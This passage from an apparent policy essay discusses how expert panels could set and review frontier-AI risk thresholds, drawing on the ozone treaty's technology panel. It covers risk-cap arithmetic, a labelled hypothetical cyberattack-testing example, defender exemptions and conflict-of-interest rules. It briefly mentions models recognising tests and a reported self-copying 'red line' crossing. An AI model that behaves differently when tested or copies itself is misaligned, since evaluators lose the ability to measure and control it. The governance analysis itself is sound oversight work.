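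It can be hard to tell whether a change loosens a rule. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups make and use them. According to Bello, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic could fairly call this a clarification, though a critic could just as fairly say the company loosened the threshold after a model had crossed it.

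A panel could settle such disputes with a mechanical test. It would keep a list of every model assessed in the past year and apply both the old and the new wording to each. If the new wording excluded any model that the old wording covered, the change would count as a loosening and need, for example, a two-thirds vote and a longer comment period. The test could miss a loosening that affects only models that do not exist yet, but the two sides could no longer dispute whether a change excludes any model on the list.

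### Who decides how much risk to accept?

Nearly everyone says society should choose the thresholds. Altman and Brockman say it should decide how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and OpenAI's June framework assigns such choices to democratic governments. Khan adds that governments will need their own experts for this, because a legislature that only approves a company's proposal has not really made the choice.

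The numbers show why this cannot be left to technicians. As an example of a risk cap, Lifland and colleagues suggest that each company must create less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. That sounds strict, but a steady 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11

Khan counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. If all five operated at the limit and their risks were independent, the combined yearly risk would be about 45%:

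1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

The true figure would be lower if some of the risks overlapped or the companies stayed well below the cap, and Lifland and colleagues offer 1% only as an illustration. But very few voters would knowingly accept a figure close to this. A panel's job would be to do this kind of calculation in public before a government adopted the number.

Experts also don't agree on how to set risk thresholds. In the survey, expert opinion (0.63), other industries' limits (0.61) and cost-benefit comparisons (0.59) got similarly mild support as bases for them. Participants were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically stop a release, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk cap the best system in principle, but concede that its reliance on subjective estimates makes it easier for a malicious or incompetent government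 to misuse.

### An invented example, from evidence to decision

In this hypothetical example with made-up figures, a country requires developers to test any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In January, criminals use a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP to hack a water company. The regulator asks the expert panel which models can do this and which models different thresholds would cover.

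In the example, the panel builds a replica of a small company's computer network and has two teams test 80 models on it separately. The second team is worth the expense because testers can reach different results on the same models. Bello reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that two companies' models had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. The panel's two teams count how many models break into the network in at least one of five attempts, and their results agree.

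| Training compute | Models tested | Models that broke in |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 18 | 14 |
| 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 20 | 2 |
| Less than 3 × 10^24 | 30 | 0 |

The current threshold catches 17 of the 19 dangerous models. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would catch all 19 but would add 20 models to the testing programme, 18 of them harmless by this measure. At $200,000 per test, the extra tests would cost $4 million, or $2 million for each extra dangerous model caught. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would save $2.4 million and miss three more dangerous models.

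The panel can report from the last row that dangerous models are probably rare among the smallest models, but not that there are none. If one in ten were dangerous, a random sample of 30 would still contain none about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). Some of the models that failed might also have succeeded with better tools, which is why OpenAI calls the results of its own evaluations "a lower bound".

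The panel's report gives these figures, the costs and the assumptions, but does not recommend a threshold. In a minority view, two members write that both of the smaller dangerous models were trained on a larger model's answers, and argue that the law should cover such models directly instead of lowering the threshold for everyone. One panel member works for the company that made one of the two smaller models. That member answers questions about how the company trained the model but leaves before the others discuss what to write.

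The regulator lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^24 for the cyberattack test only, and for one year. It publishes its reasons, including its view that $4 million is a reasonable price for finding two models that could each cut off a town's water. The legislature has four weeks to overturn the decision but lets it stand.

If the tests take four weeks, the draft and comments three, and the regulator's decision one, the new threshold applies after 12 weeks. That would be very fast by the ozone treaty's standards, but at METR's current rate, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow about 1.7 times in those 12 weeks. The panel would also have to start preparing the next test almost immediately.

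### Exemptions for defenders

A threshold that restricts dangerous models also affects people who need those models for protection. Suppose a security firm wants to use a restricted model to find weaknesses in hospital software before criminals do. The ozone treaty's essential-use test would apply fairly directly. The firm would have to show that the work matters for health or safety, that no safer model can do it, and that it has taken reasonable steps to limit the danger.

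An AI panel could check the second condition much better than the methyl bromide committee could check a strawberry grower's claims. It could give the safer model and the restricted model the same old version of a program with 100 known faults. If the restricted model found 85, the firm would have a weak case if the safer model found 80, but a strong one if the safer model found only 30 because its safeguards kept blocking the work.

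The exemption could then set conditions. Only named employees of the firm would use the model, and only on the developer's servers, with a log of every request. The firm would report each fault to the software's maker and would have to reapply after a year. Anthropic recommends that anyone with access to versions of a model with reduced safeguards have correspondingly strong security, and the panel could require that too.

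Anthropic already runs a private version of such a system. In April 2026 it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Its November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A company can therefore separate the two groups of users without training two models.

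The important difference is that Anthropic both chooses the users and sells them the product. It knows its model better than any panel would, and it has good reason to avoid a scandal. But it also has a commercial reason to favour large customers, and a firm it turns down may see a competitor get access. A public panel could apply one standard to every applicant and every developer.

The panel would also have to track how many people have access under all the exemptions combined, even if each request looks reasonable. If 500 organisations each had 20 approved users, 10,000 people would have access. If each account had a one in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, thieves would get about one account a year on average. Reviewing requests one at a time would not reveal this, so the panel would need to report on all exemptions together. It should probably also have a quick route for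 emergencies, as the ozone treaty has for pest outbreaks, because a hospital under attack cannot wait for the next meeting.

### Money, jobs and access

The experts who understand frontier models best have usually worked for the companies that make them, and many still depend on those companies in some way.

Shares are the most obvious problem. Suppose a panel member left an AI company two years ago and still owns $2 million of its stock. If a stricter threshold would reduce the company's value by 5%, the member stands to lose $100,000 by supporting it. Disclosing the shares tells governments about the interest but does not remove it. Selling them would remove it, but shares in a private company often can't be sold until it goes public or arranges a sale. The member could stay out of any decision that affects the company, but a general threshold affects every company at once. It also affects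 their rivals and suppliers, so a rule that covered only shares in frontier developers would miss, for example, a large holding in a chip maker.

Disclosure rules don't cover **future jobs**, and the ozone treaty sets no waiting period before panel members can take one. Anthropic suggests "post-employment cooling-off periods" for the outside evaluators who assess individual models, and a panel could use them too. With about five frontier developers in the country, a ban on working for any of them would put off many good candidates. A government could pay members during the waiting period, or limit the ban to companies whose models the member had judged. The second option is cheaper, but it would do little to protect the independence of a panel that advises on thresholds for the whole industry.

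Control over **access** gives companies influence over evaluators even when they don't pay them. Evaluators who write a harsh report may worry that the company will be less helpful next time. OpenAI's June framework would have CAISI develop its testing methods with the firms it tests. Khan sees this as a choice made for speed, because the government could acquire the models, methods and staff to do the work alone. Khan also thinks that, with so few frontier labs, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

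Anthropic's framework handles access fairly well. Evaluators would have a right to the company's most capable models, its unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to their questions. They could publish their disagreements and say whether the company had removed too much from the public version. But someone still has to rule on disputed redactions. For the similar reports in OpenAI's framework, Khan suggests that companies file a full confidential copy with a regulator, who could check what the public version left out.

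The framework also tries to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires the most lenient evaluator it can find. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. If one evaluator in five were too lenient, a company that could choose would pick that one every time. Under random assignment, it would get that evaluator only one year in five, on average.

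### How strict should the conflict rules be?

The EU's scientific panel has the strictest rule on membership. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, its experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, they must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. TEAP has similar rules on instructions and disclosure, but it lets company employees serve and excludes them only from particular topics.

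Anthropic's proposed safeguards for evaluators are close to the EU's approach. An evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer it reviews, and its reviewers could not have major conflicts of interest. To get a licence, it would have to certify its independence, perhaps by disclosing its funding, shares, board seats and past employment. This goes further than the ozone rules on funding, which only require TEAP members to disclose support from an employer or an industry association.

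A serious objection to excluding company staff is that the panel would lack practical knowledge. The ozone panels knew which substitutes worked because they included engineers who were testing them. An AI panel made up of professors might not know how companies train their latest models, which tests those models have learned to recognise, or how easily a developer could get around a new threshold. It might then choose a threshold that seemed sensible but failed within weeks. The objection is stronger for AI than it was for the ozone panels because the leading labs are secretive.

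The first ozone technology panel suggests a partial answer, because it left out employees of CFC producers and recruited heavily from companies that used CFCs. For AI, the equivalent companies would be banks, hospitals, software firms and security companies. Their engineers know how models behave in practice, where safeguards get in the way and which cheaper products would be good enough. But they know much less about training models, and many of their employers depend on a frontier developer for a product they cannot easily replace.

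The panel could also treat company staff as witnesses. They would have to answer its questions truthfully and could comment on a draft, but would not help write the findings. TEAP already allows a fully recused member to answer questions. However, a panel can only ask about things it has thought of, and witnesses may not volunteer other information that could hurt their employer. Whistleblower protection would help a little.

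Governments could also hire people who have recently left the companies, on condition that they sell their shares when they can. These experts would know what to ask, but their knowledge would quickly go out of date. Some may be willing to be tough on their old employers. More than 1,000 frontier AI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development, which suggests that not everyone who works for a lab shares its commercial interests.

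TEAP's other defence was that experts from rival companies checked each other's claims, which may work less well for AI. Experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could certainly find flaws in each other's claims. But they couldn't explain their own companies' best training methods in front of each other, and all three companies might prefer a threshold that was easy for large companies to meet and hard for small ones.

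The most workable arrangement is probably to divide the job. Company employees could sit on technical committees that design tests and describe what models can do, where their knowledge is most valuable and other members can check their claims by experiment. A separate panel without current employees or shareholders would compare the thresholds and report to the government. The survey supports this division, since the experts wanted to hear from AI companies but strongly opposed letting them set thresholds alone. Companies would still have influence, because whoever designs a test affects which models pass it, but the people reviewing a test that seemed too easy would not work for a company that had passed it.
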